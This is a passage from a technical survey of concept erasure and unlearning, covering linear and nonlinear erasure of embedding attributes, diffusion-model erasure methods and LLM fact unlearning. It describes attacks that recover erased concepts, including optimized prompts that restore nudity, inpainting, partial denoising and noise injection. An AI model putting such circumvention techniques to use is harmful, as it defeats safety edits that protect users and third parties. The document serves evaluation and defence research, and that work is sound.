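Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the embedding, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is its covariance with the attribute, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part along $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the direction linked to the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes one direction out of 768 in the language model BERT. No other linear edit that meets the condition changes the embeddings less in mean squared distance.

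LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT embeddings of the scrubbed-biography dataset to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a concept harms performance much more when the model depends on that concept. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions had no effect.

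### What a linear guarantee misses

Suppose the embeddings have only two coordinates and take four equally likely values. In class A they are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and in class B they are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so the covariance with the class is zero and LEACE would change nothing. Code class A as $+1$ and class B as $-1$. A linear predictor $a x_1 + b x_2 + c$ then has an expected squared error of

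$$1 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2$$

which is smallest when all three numbers are zero, that is, when the predictor ignores the embedding. Yet the product $x_1 x_2$ is $1$ for every point in class A and $-1$ for every point in class B, so multiplying the coordinates gives the class exactly.

Even for linear rules, the guarantee covers convex losses but not the number of correct answers. For example, the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1" gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two.

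Real embeddings behave much like this example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, testing 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, a linear classifier recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, the linear classifier scored exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees this score by construction, so a developer who runs only that test learns nothing about new data.

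If a developer erases a concept linearly at one layer of a generative model, the later layers may still be able to recover it because they are nonlinear.

### When a correct guess is not a failure of erasure

Removing every correlate would ruin most texts and embeddings. A nursing note that left out sickle-cell disease, asthma and hypertension would be of little use to a doctor. If the useful information is correlated with the attribute, some correct guesses are unavoidable.

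He and colleagues separate these guesses from real leaks. They call it imputation when an observer infers the attribute from information that the release is supposed to provide, and conditional leakage when the embedding reveals something more. Their example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share embeddings that help others detect a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, which would disclose past treatment. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also show a tube, compared with 1% of the others. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube. If $\pi_1$ is the share of images with a tube that show a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ is the same share among images without one, the best AUC from the diagnosis alone is

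$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\pi_1 - \pi_0|}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.880 - 0.109}{2} \approx 0.886$$

An observer could guess just as accurately if the hospital released only the diagnoses, so such guesses reflect population statistics and aren't evidence that the erasure failed. To test whether the embedding reveals more than the diagnosis does, He and colleagues compared images with the same diagnosis, where knowing the diagnosis no longer helps and random guessing scores 0.5.

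| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the deleted attribute could still be predicted with a score of 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, so a good deal of information leaked beyond what the diagnosis provides. This leakage is easy to miss in the overall score of 0.804, which is below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone.

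LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect, and simple arithmetic explains why. Let $d$ be the average difference in the classifier's score between images with and without a collapsed lung, and assume it is the same with or without a tube. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores for healthy lungs with and without a tube. LEACE requires images with and without a tube to have the same average score overall:

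$$m_1 + 0.88\,d = m_0 + 0.11\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_1 - m_0 = -0.77\,d$$

Among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must therefore score lower than those without one. This makes treated collapsed lungs look healthier than they are, and it reveals the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that whenever a binary label, such as the diagnosis, is correlated with a binary attribute, such as the tube, an embedding can't satisfy LEACE's condition both overall and within each label value unless it loses the linear signal for the label.

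Their alternative, in the last column of the table, equalizes the means only among images with the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis. In an audit of all images together, it would have appeared to leak more than LEACE. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups, raised a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes among images with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

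The same reasoning helps explain the earlier studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced their biographies by occupation, so the 68.2% can't come from knowing which jobs men and women tend to have. In Boston, Adam and colleagues still got an AUC of 0.80 among patients with diabetes and 0.82 among those with hypertension, so neither illness alone explains their result, although they never held all illnesses fixed at once. Much of what Llama inferred from the ChatGPT histories looks more like imputation from people's interests.

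Someone still has to decide which information is permitted, and the data can't be used to decide this. A note on bruising is medically useful, but if nurses record bruises less often on dark skin, that flaw in care means the note also reveals race. The no-advantage standard is stricter here as well. An observer who already has the diagnosis gains nothing from imputation, but one who can get the diagnosis only by analysing the released embedding has learned about the tube from the release.

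### What nonlinear erasure achieves and costs

Newer methods try to stop nonlinear classifiers too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of small networks that transform the embedding step by step. Each network reduces HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. In suitable forms, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent, so it would detect the pattern in the four-point example. In the main tests, their method, Obliviator, reduced the accuracy of several nonlinear classifiers to about that of always guessing the larger group, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher.

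This protection can also remove useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares methods on BERT embeddings of the biographies when gender accuracy is about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 61% when erasure used profession labels and 56% when it didn't. The paper's own method kept it at about 74% without the labels. That method trains one network to compress the embedding and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training includes an HSIC penalty to remove it.

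Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would keep as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false for biographies because gender and occupation are correlated. They report that small departures from this assumption did little damage in a simulation. On embeddings from a Llama model, their method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with around 63% accuracy, so some gender information probably remained.

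It is still unclear how much other information must be lost when an attribute is erased. *Obliviator* lost little profession accuracy on embeddings from the larger DeepSeek model when it had the labels, and Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects how a model mixes its information and not necessarily a link in the real world. However, their results worsened when they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in a set of tweets. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that strong erasure often meant removing a large part of the embedding space, which can make the embeddings less useful. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) mentions the extreme case of replacing every embedding with random numbers, which erases the attribute perfectly but also erases all other information.

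A score near chance also shows only that the classifiers the researchers tried could not predict the attribute. An embedding could in principle contain an attribute in an encrypted form that no practical classifier would find. Partly for this reason, *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can reliably block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

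Even full independence doesn't protect against an observer with other information. In the four-point example, suppose the developer releases only the first coordinate. It is independent of the class, so no classifier can predict the class from it. But an observer who learns the second coordinate elsewhere can multiply the two and get the class every time.

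## Completing an erased concept from an image or a related prompt

After a developer erases a concept from an image model, an observer can give the model part of a picture that shows the concept, or a prompt that describes it without naming it. If the model then draws the concept, the developer has removed its link to the name, but the model can still produce it.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in this way on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Four of the methods were gradient ascent, UCE and the two versions of ESD. The other three were Task Vector, RECE and STEREO. Task Vector trains a copy of the model on pictures of the target, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. RECE extends UCE by calculating which embeddings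 would still produce the target and editing the model's response to those as well. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains the model to resist them.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations for why an erased model no longer draws a church when given the prompt "church". In guidance-based avoidance, the word no longer steers the model toward churches, but the model could still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the model has become unlikely to draw a church under any prompt.

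The guidance formula makes the difference precise. In a perfectly trained diffusion model, the predicted noise points away from probable pictures, which is why subtracting it improves the picture. If $p$ is probability and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, then

$$\epsilon(x_t) = -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(x_t), \qquad \epsilon(x_t, c) = -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c)$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid c)$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(c \mid x_t)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the guided prediction becomes

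$$\tilde{\epsilon} = -\sigma_t\,[\,\nabla \log p(x_t) + \alpha \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)\,]$$

The first term depends on how common a picture is, whatever the prompt, and the second on how well the picture matches the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term, while destruction lowers $p(x_t)$ for pictures of churches. To tell avoidance from destruction, a tester can bring the model close to a picture of a church in some other way and see whether it completes the picture.

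Lu and colleagues also erased concepts gradually, generating pictures from the target's name as they went. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures degraded steadily towards a neighbouring concept. With ESD, they changed abruptly and became more varied, as expected if the prompt had simply stopped guiding the model. Some methods, however, behave like one type in one test and like the other type in another.

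### Filling a hole in a picture

In inpainting, a model fills in a masked part of a picture to fit the rest. Lu and colleagues masked the central 225-by-225-pixel square in 512-by-512-pixel pictures of each target and had the erased models fill it in. An image classifier then recognized the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the base model. It at first seems, then, that none of the seven methods had removed much.

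But the mask covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier also receives the rest. When the middle of a church is masked, the roof and perhaps a steeple are still visible. Running the classifier on the pictures with the masked area left white would show how much of the score comes from the visible part.

A better measure covers only the filled square, which Lu and colleagues scored with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. The methods differ much more on this measure. ESD-u had almost the same whole-picture score as UCE (68.5% and 69.1%), but inside the hole it scored 23.9, compared with 26.9 for UCE and 29.5 for the base model. STEREO scored lowest, at 22.7. As a rough reference, models erased by gradient ascent averaged 24.3 when prompted with the target's name, and the classifier recognized the target in only 0.6% of those pictures. A small patch isn't strictly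 comparable with a whole picture, but ESD-u and STEREO probably put little of the target into the hole. UCE, ESD-x and RECE put in more, though less than the base model. Lu and colleagues single out Task Vector for painting recognizable targets despite resisting other attacks, and its score of 25.9 moderately supports this.

### Finishing a picture that the base model began

Another test gives the erased model a partly denoised image to finish. The base model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the target's name as the prompt, and the erased model runs the rest. After five steps the image still looks much like static, but its rough layout is already forming. The idea goes back to *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), which used white-box access to expose weaknesses in existing erasure methods.

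The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognized the target, except in the last column, which shows how often the erased models still drew other concepts correctly. The 10-step figures come from an early version of the paper.

| Method | Plain prompt | After 5 base-model steps | After 10 base-model steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
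| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

With the plain prompt alone, all seven methods look successful, which gives a developer little reason to prefer one over another. They split into two groups when the base model runs the first five steps and the erased model finishes the image. UCE rises from 4.4% to 42.7%, while gradient ascent and Task Vector hardly change. Every erased model received the same kind of half-finished picture, so the difference must come from the models. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD evidently left much of the ability to draw the target intact.

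STEREO is harder to classify because it resists after five steps but reaches 21.2% after ten. It may still contain the target and steer away from it only in the early steps, or ten steps may fix so much of the picture that almost any working model could finish it. Gradient ascent damaged other concepts about as badly as STEREO did but reached only 3.2% after ten steps. This favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because gradient ascent can push the target's probability below what it would be in a model that had never seen the target. Its low scores therefore don't show how often such a model would finish the picture.

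An attacker would gain little from this test, since anyone who can run the base model for five steps can also run it for fifty. The test is instead useful as evidence of what the erased model still contains.

### Adding noise during generation

A sampler carries out the denoising steps in a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion often uses a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise into the same picture. Other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. Lu and colleagues increased this noise beyond the usual amount so that the erased model would generate pictures it normally doesn't produce. They used the target's plain name as the prompt and didn't have to train anything or search for a special input.

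The method raised recognition to 21.9% for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x, but only to 1.1% for STEREO. With churches, it succeeded in some cases where attacks that optimize the input had failed. However, much of the increase came from randomness that any user can turn on. A standard random sampler alone brought UCE to 16.9%, ESD-x to 20.4% and ESD-u to 13.0%. For the extra-noise test, the researchers tried 24 noise settings per prompt and kept the picture that CLIP rated the best match, so some of the remaining gain may reflect the number of attempts.

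Lu and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument that extra noise makes the target reachable. The argument assumes that the erased model still contains traces of the target, so only the measured rates can show that those traces exist.

In the final version of their paper, Lu and colleagues added a classifier that recognizes the target in partly generated images and steers each step towards it. They report that this recovered the target from UCE-erased models 45.6% of the time, or 75.6% when combined with extra noise. With the same guidance, models erased by gradient ascent produced the target only 4.1% of the time, so the classifier can't produce a church on its own. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also found that erased concepts return through inputs other than text.

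### Narrower words and added adjectives

Most users can change only the prompt. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested what happens when a prompt names something narrower than the erased concept. They combined each of 79 everyday objects, from 11 broader categories such as "vehicle" and "food", with up to three adjectives of size, colour and material. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They tested six erasure methods, including UCE, RECE and ESD, and generated four pictures per prompt.

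Erasing a broad category did little to stop the model from generating its members. After UCE erased "vehicle", CLIP still classified 94.2% of the images generated from prompts like "car" and "red car" as vehicles, compared with 95.7% before erasure. The rate stayed above 80% with every method for seven of the 11 categories. The lowest rate was 57.4%, after a method called MACE erased "indoor" objects.

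Erased objects also reappeared when the prompt included an adjective. Models with "bird" erased stopped drawing birds for that prompt but still drew them for "red bird". After a single object was erased, the models still produced it in 23% to 34% of pictures on average across all its variants, as measured with CLIP. For "cup", the plain word produced a cup less than 10% of the time with the four methods for which Saha and colleagues give a figure.

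Some objects seemed much easier to erase than others, partly because CLIP recognized them less often to begin with. Forks survived erasure by UCE in only 9.5% of pictures, but CLIP had recognized forks in only 37.3% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 97.4% for teddy bears.

If a model still draws cars after "vehicle" is erased, that is a weakness only if the developer wanted cars erased too. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably does, and could list the types of vehicle separately. Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. Models still drew couches after an edit that covered all 63 variants at once.

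### Why the edit doesn't reach related words

Many erasure methods train the model to respond to the target's name as the base model responds to some substitute, such as an empty prompt. Let $a$ be the edited model's noise prediction for the name, $b$ the base model's prediction for the substitute, and $o$ the base model's original prediction for the name. Suppose training brings the squared distance between $a$ and $b$ down to $\delta$, while the squared distance between $o$ and $b$ is a larger number $\Delta$. By the triangle inequality,

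$$\lVert a - o \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert o - b \rVert - \lVert a - b \rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\Delta} - \sqrt{\delta}$$

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind to show that successful training must move the model's response away from the original. But the bound applies only to the prompt used in training, so it doesn't limit how the model responds to other words for the same concept, let alone to a half-finished picture.

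After ESD erased one word for nudity, Li and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed considerably for that word and its nearest synonym, but little for three other related words. The edited model still drew nudity for 20.4% of ordinary test prompts, and for 76.1% once an attacker had optimized the wording. They argue that if the developer picks a word to erase that is far from the centre of the concept, the rest of the concept may survive.

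### Colours on the wrong object

Saha and colleagues also tested prompts that named two objects, one of them erased, and gave the erased one an adjective. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant, which they call attribute leakage. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of the unedited model's images and in 52.1% to 61.1% of images after erasure.

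The cross-attention layers are a likely cause. In one example, the word "wooden" acted mainly on the region where a bench was forming. With the bench erased, the word acted on a bird instead, and the picture showed a wooden bird.

In attribute leakage, the model puts a colour the user typed in the wrong place. This is unrelated to attribute inference about people, because the observer learns nothing undisclosed. If anything, a stray colour resembles a removal trace, because it suggests that the colour word has lost the object it described. It would be a weak trace, since the base model makes the same mistake in about a third of its pictures.

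### Descriptions without the name

A user can also describe an erased concept without naming it. *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), includes descriptions that ChatGPT wrote to avoid each concept's name. One for "dog" describes a loyal companion that wags its tail and is often eager for a walk. Together, such details can identify the concept, just as quasi-identifiers can identify a person in de-identified text.

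People can identify the concepts from the descriptions. In the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers tried to pick the intended concept from five options. They were right every time for objects, 93% of the time for celebrities and 80% of the time for artistic styles.

Wei and colleagues report the share of pictures without the target. The results for 79 everyday objects are reversed here to give the share in which a classifier found the target. The last two columns show how often the model still drew other objects on request.

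| Model | Object's name (%) | Short description (%) | Long description (%) | Random other objects (%) | Similar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| After MACE | 1.4 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| After ESD | 10.3 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| After UCE | 17.4 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |

When the prompt is only the object's name, MACE erases the object far better than UCE, but UCE does slightly better with long descriptions. MACE redirects the name of an object, such as a cat or bicycle, to the unrelated concept "sky", while UCE redirects it to a broader category such as "animal". This may help explain MACE's strong result with names. With long descriptions, the object still appears in nearly a third of MACE's pictures, compared with about three quarters before erasure.

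The excellent scores for celebrities are almost no evidence that erasure worked, because long descriptions rarely produced the right person even in the base model. They did so in only 7.5% of the base model's pictures, and in less than 3% after erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE.

A high erasure score for an artistic style can be misleading if the base model rarely produced that style from the same prompts. Given long descriptions, the base model showed the artist's style in 10.9% of pictures, and MACE lowered this to 6.9%, a reduction of little more than a third. With the artist's name as the prompt, MACE cut the rate from 67.8% to 3.6%, a reduction of about 95%. Some of the 6.9% may be classifier errors, in which case MACE removed more than this comparison suggests.

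The classifier is a weak point for objects too. Wei and colleagues compared its labels with human ones by dividing the number of labels both gave by the number either gave. This agreement averaged 0.97 for the base model's pictures but 0.68 for those from erased models. The drop partly reflects the prompts, because the base model's prompts all named the object, while some of the erased models' prompts only described it. Still, small differences between erasure methods may not mean much.

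### The cost of thorough removal

In Lu and colleagues' results, the methods that best resist completion also do the most damage to other concepts, and ranking all seven methods by resistance or by damage gives almost the same order. Gradient ascent, STEREO and Task Vector kept the target below 4% after five base-model steps, but models erased with them drew other concepts correctly only 52% to 60% of the time. With the other four methods, models drew other concepts correctly 70% to 75% of the time, but the target returned at least 32% of the time.

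Some of this loss is hard to avoid because neighbouring concepts share features. After "cup" was erased, CLIP's recognition rate for wine glasses fell from 91.2% to between 41.5% and 47.4%, depending on the method. A model that can't draw a rounded vessel with a rim will have trouble with both. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch. Current methods can't control this precisely, and a test can't count the loss of Munch as damage until someone decides whether his style should remain.

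However, methods that do more damage to other concepts don't always remove the target more thoroughly. In *EMMA*, ESD was worse than UCE at removing objects when prompts described them at length, and it also harmed similar objects more. With artistic styles, ESD removed the target only slightly better than MACE, producing it in 1.7% of pictures when prompted with the artist's name, compared with 3.6% for MACE. But ESD-erased models could draw similar artists' styles only 20.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for MACE and 68.7% for the base model. In tests by Saha and colleagues, RECE removed objects and their variants more thoroughly than a method called SPM, and it also preserved other objects slightly better.

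These comparisons suggest that developers can still improve erasure and the protection of other concepts at the same time. *AEGIS* attempts this by searching for an embedding near the centre of the concept, instead of relying on a single word chosen by hand, and steering the model away from it. It also pulls the weights back towards their original values to protect other concepts, but drops the part of each pull that would undo the erasure. Adding such an embedding to ESD cut the success rate of optimized prompts for nudity from 76.1% to 26.1%, and *AEGIS* reports little effect on unrelated concepts. All these attacks work through the prompt, so they don't show whether the model could still complete a partial picture of the erased concept. *VisualErase* (2026) instead learns what to erase from pairs of pictures that differ only in the target.

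Methods that suppress a concept during generation, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, involve a similar compromise in how strongly they steer. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a direction derived from a broad description of unsafe content mixes many features. Weak steering therefore leaves the concept in the picture, while strong steering also suppresses harmless features and lowers image quality.

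## Deducing an unlearned fact from retained facts

Suppose a language model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that her husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A developer makes the model unlearn only the first fact. Anyone who extracts the other two can still deduce it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use this invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* to argue that unlearning a fact also means dealing with the facts that imply it.

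### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, and let $R$ be a set of rules such as

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and everything the rules can add to it, including facts that follow from other deduced facts. If an unlearning method removes the facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

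$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

Superficial unlearning removes the target but leaves it in the closure.

A method that made the model forget everything would also pass this test. Wu and colleagues therefore define a minimal deep unlearning set as a set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of the target, where restoring any of them would make the target deducible again. A target can have several such sets. In the example above, the developer could remove either the name of Camila's husband or the name of Wyatt's father.

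### Recall and accuracy in a small family

Imagine a model that knows ten facts: the target, Camila's husband, Wyatt's father, Wyatt's mother (Camila) and six biographical details, such as Xavier's job. Besides the rule above, there is a rule that a person's mother has that person as a child. The target then follows from the mother fact alone, or from the husband and father facts together. This gives two minimal deep unlearning sets:

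- target, mother, husband
- target, mother, father

Recall is the largest share of any one minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model kept. If a method removes the target, the husband and, by accident, Xavier's job, then

$$\text{recall} = \max\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

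The target still follows from the mother fact. If the method removes that fact too, recall rises to 1 and accuracy stays the same.

The target stops being deducible exactly when recall reaches 1. If the method has removed a whole minimal set, the deduction is blocked, and removing more facts can't restore it. Conversely, if the deduction is blocked, we can put removed facts back one at a time as long as the deduction stays blocked. The facts we can't put back form a minimal set, all of which the method had removed. At a recall of 0.8, the target still follows from the facts that remain.

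### The first tests on an invented family network

To measure this in real models, Wu and colleagues built EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They invented the people because existing databases had gaps, for example listing country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. They trained four language models, the largest being Llama3-8b, on the dataset and then unlearned 55 family facts one at a time.

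The study compared four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, Task Vector and Who's Harry Potter. Who's Harry Potter trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then lowers the probability of words that the copy makes more likely. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself with little damage, but no method averaged 0.8 or more on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which means the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept in order to forget one. Accuracy for the other combinations of method and model ranged from 0.07 to 0.74. Because any recall below 1 leaves the target deducible, blocking every deduction would probably remove more of the facts that should be kept than these figures show.

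Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten facts. Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can be too slow to do exactly, so Wu and colleagues generated many sets at random and used the best match, which may make their recall figures slightly too low.

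### Evidence that makes a fact probable

The rule about husbands and fathers isn't always true, since Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother. Outside an invented dataset, much of the evidence for a fact only makes it likely. Someone who runs a company's operations and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive, but no rule guarantees it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a language model instead of rules to judge whether unlearned facts could still be deduced. They chose 200 facts that Llama 3 8B had learned and 200 that Qwen2.5 7B had learned, from a database built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning these target facts, they asked each model about related facts that could link a target's subject to its object in up to three steps. They kept the related facts that the model confirmed with enough confidence, and OpenAI's o4-mini rated from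 0 to 5 how well these supported the target. Effectiveness is the average proportional fall in this rating, so 0 means that unlearning made no difference and 1 means that none of the facts given to o4-mini still support the target.

In tests of five unlearning methods across 40 settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower in most settings when the test included related facts as well as the target. In more than half, it was over 30% lower. In one setting on Llama, SCRUB scored 0.211 on the target alone but 0.033 with the related facts. The gap was sometimes small because the model had also lost most of what surrounded the target. NegGrad+ scored 0.956 on the target alone and 0.904 with the related facts, but the model then gave the same answer as before to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts.

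One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low to pass the confidence test. Its confidence was still fairly high that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. This is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, because an architect known for its work with a property company may not have designed every building the company owns.

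The judge also had to treat everything the model confirmed as true. To check the judge, Wei and colleagues had people rate some of the same evidence, and the ratings mostly agreed. In one disagreement, the target fact was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human rating was 4, based on a chain in which Mecklenburg County is in the town of Pineville and Pineville is in Iredell County. Both steps are false, although the conclusion is true. The judge rated the evidence 1. These scores measure what follows from the model's answers, including its mistakes. Someone who knows the area might reject the same chain.

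When Wei and colleagues counted only facts above a high confidence threshold, unlearning appeared more effective because fewer supporting facts remained. An observer could still use the facts below that threshold.

### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

A developer could block the deduction by unlearning all the supporting facts, but that would remove a lot of harmless knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a three-step method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), which is designed to find a small selection of those facts that is enough to block it.

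The first is a search for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. The software prompts the base model for facts about the subject and collects the people, places and things in the answer as candidates. Because the model may encode a relevant name without outputting it, the software also finds candidates with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the model's middle layers into words. It then prompts the model for how each candidate is related to the subject, and repeats the process from each new candidate until it reaches the object or a length limit.

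The second step verifies the paths, because a chain of connected facts doesn't necessarily imply the target. A language model checks whether the facts on each path together support it. The base model then answers a multiple-choice question about each fact, and DUMIC keeps a path only if the model answers all of its questions correctly with enough confidence.

In the third step, DUMIC finds a minimum cut. A cut contains at least one fact from every path, so removing it breaks them all. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight. The developer then unlearns the target and the facts in the cut with an existing method, such as gradient ascent or NPO.

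Take the target "Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings", from the Harry Potter books, with three supporting paths and made-up confidences:

```
Ron --0.6-- Arthur --0.9-- Ginny
Ron --0.7-- Molly --0.8-- Arthur --0.9-- Ginny
Ron --0.8-- Bill --0.5-- Ginny
```

Arthur is the father of Ron and Ginny, Molly is Ron's mother and Arthur's wife, and Bill is a brother of both. Removing the least certain fact from each path would cost $0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.8$. However, two paths share the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father, so it is cheaper to remove that fact and the link between Bill and Ginny:

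$$0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$$

No cut has a lower total weight. Breaking the path through Bill requires removing a weight of at least 0.5. A cut that keeps the link between Arthur and Ginny must remove the link between Ron and Arthur and one of the two links through Molly, for a weight of at least 1.3 instead of 0.9. The minimum cut leaves four of the six supporting facts in the model, including the names of Ron's parents.

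Confidence is only a rough measure of what a model loses. The cut assigns the same value to two equally certain facts, even though one, such as the name of Ginny's father, may help answer many other questions and the other may help answer none.

### Results on Harry Potter facts

Wang and colleagues built a reference graph of 4,122 relationships from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths in this graph. They then compared unlearning only the targets, the targets plus all the supporting facts found by the search, and the targets plus the minimum cut.

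Their effectiveness score has the same name as that of Wei and colleagues but measures something different. A path is only as strong as its least certain fact, so its score is the proportional fall in that confidence:

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{\min_{t \in P} C_{\text{after}}(t)}{\min_{t \in P} C_{\text{before}}(t)}$$

A path scores 1 if the model wrongly answers a question about any fact on it or chooses "Unknown". The final score is an average over each target's paths, then over the targets. Local knowledge is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before unlearning.

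The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term, which also trains the model on examples it should keep.

| Model and facts unlearned | Number of facts | Effectiveness | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B, all support found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
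| Qwen3.5-27B, all support found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, removing all the support raised effectiveness to almost 1 but changed about four in five of the answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but achieved only about a third of the improvement in effectiveness. The minimum cut worked much better on Qwen, where it achieved over four fifths of the improvement and left 89% of the answers about nearby facts unchanged.

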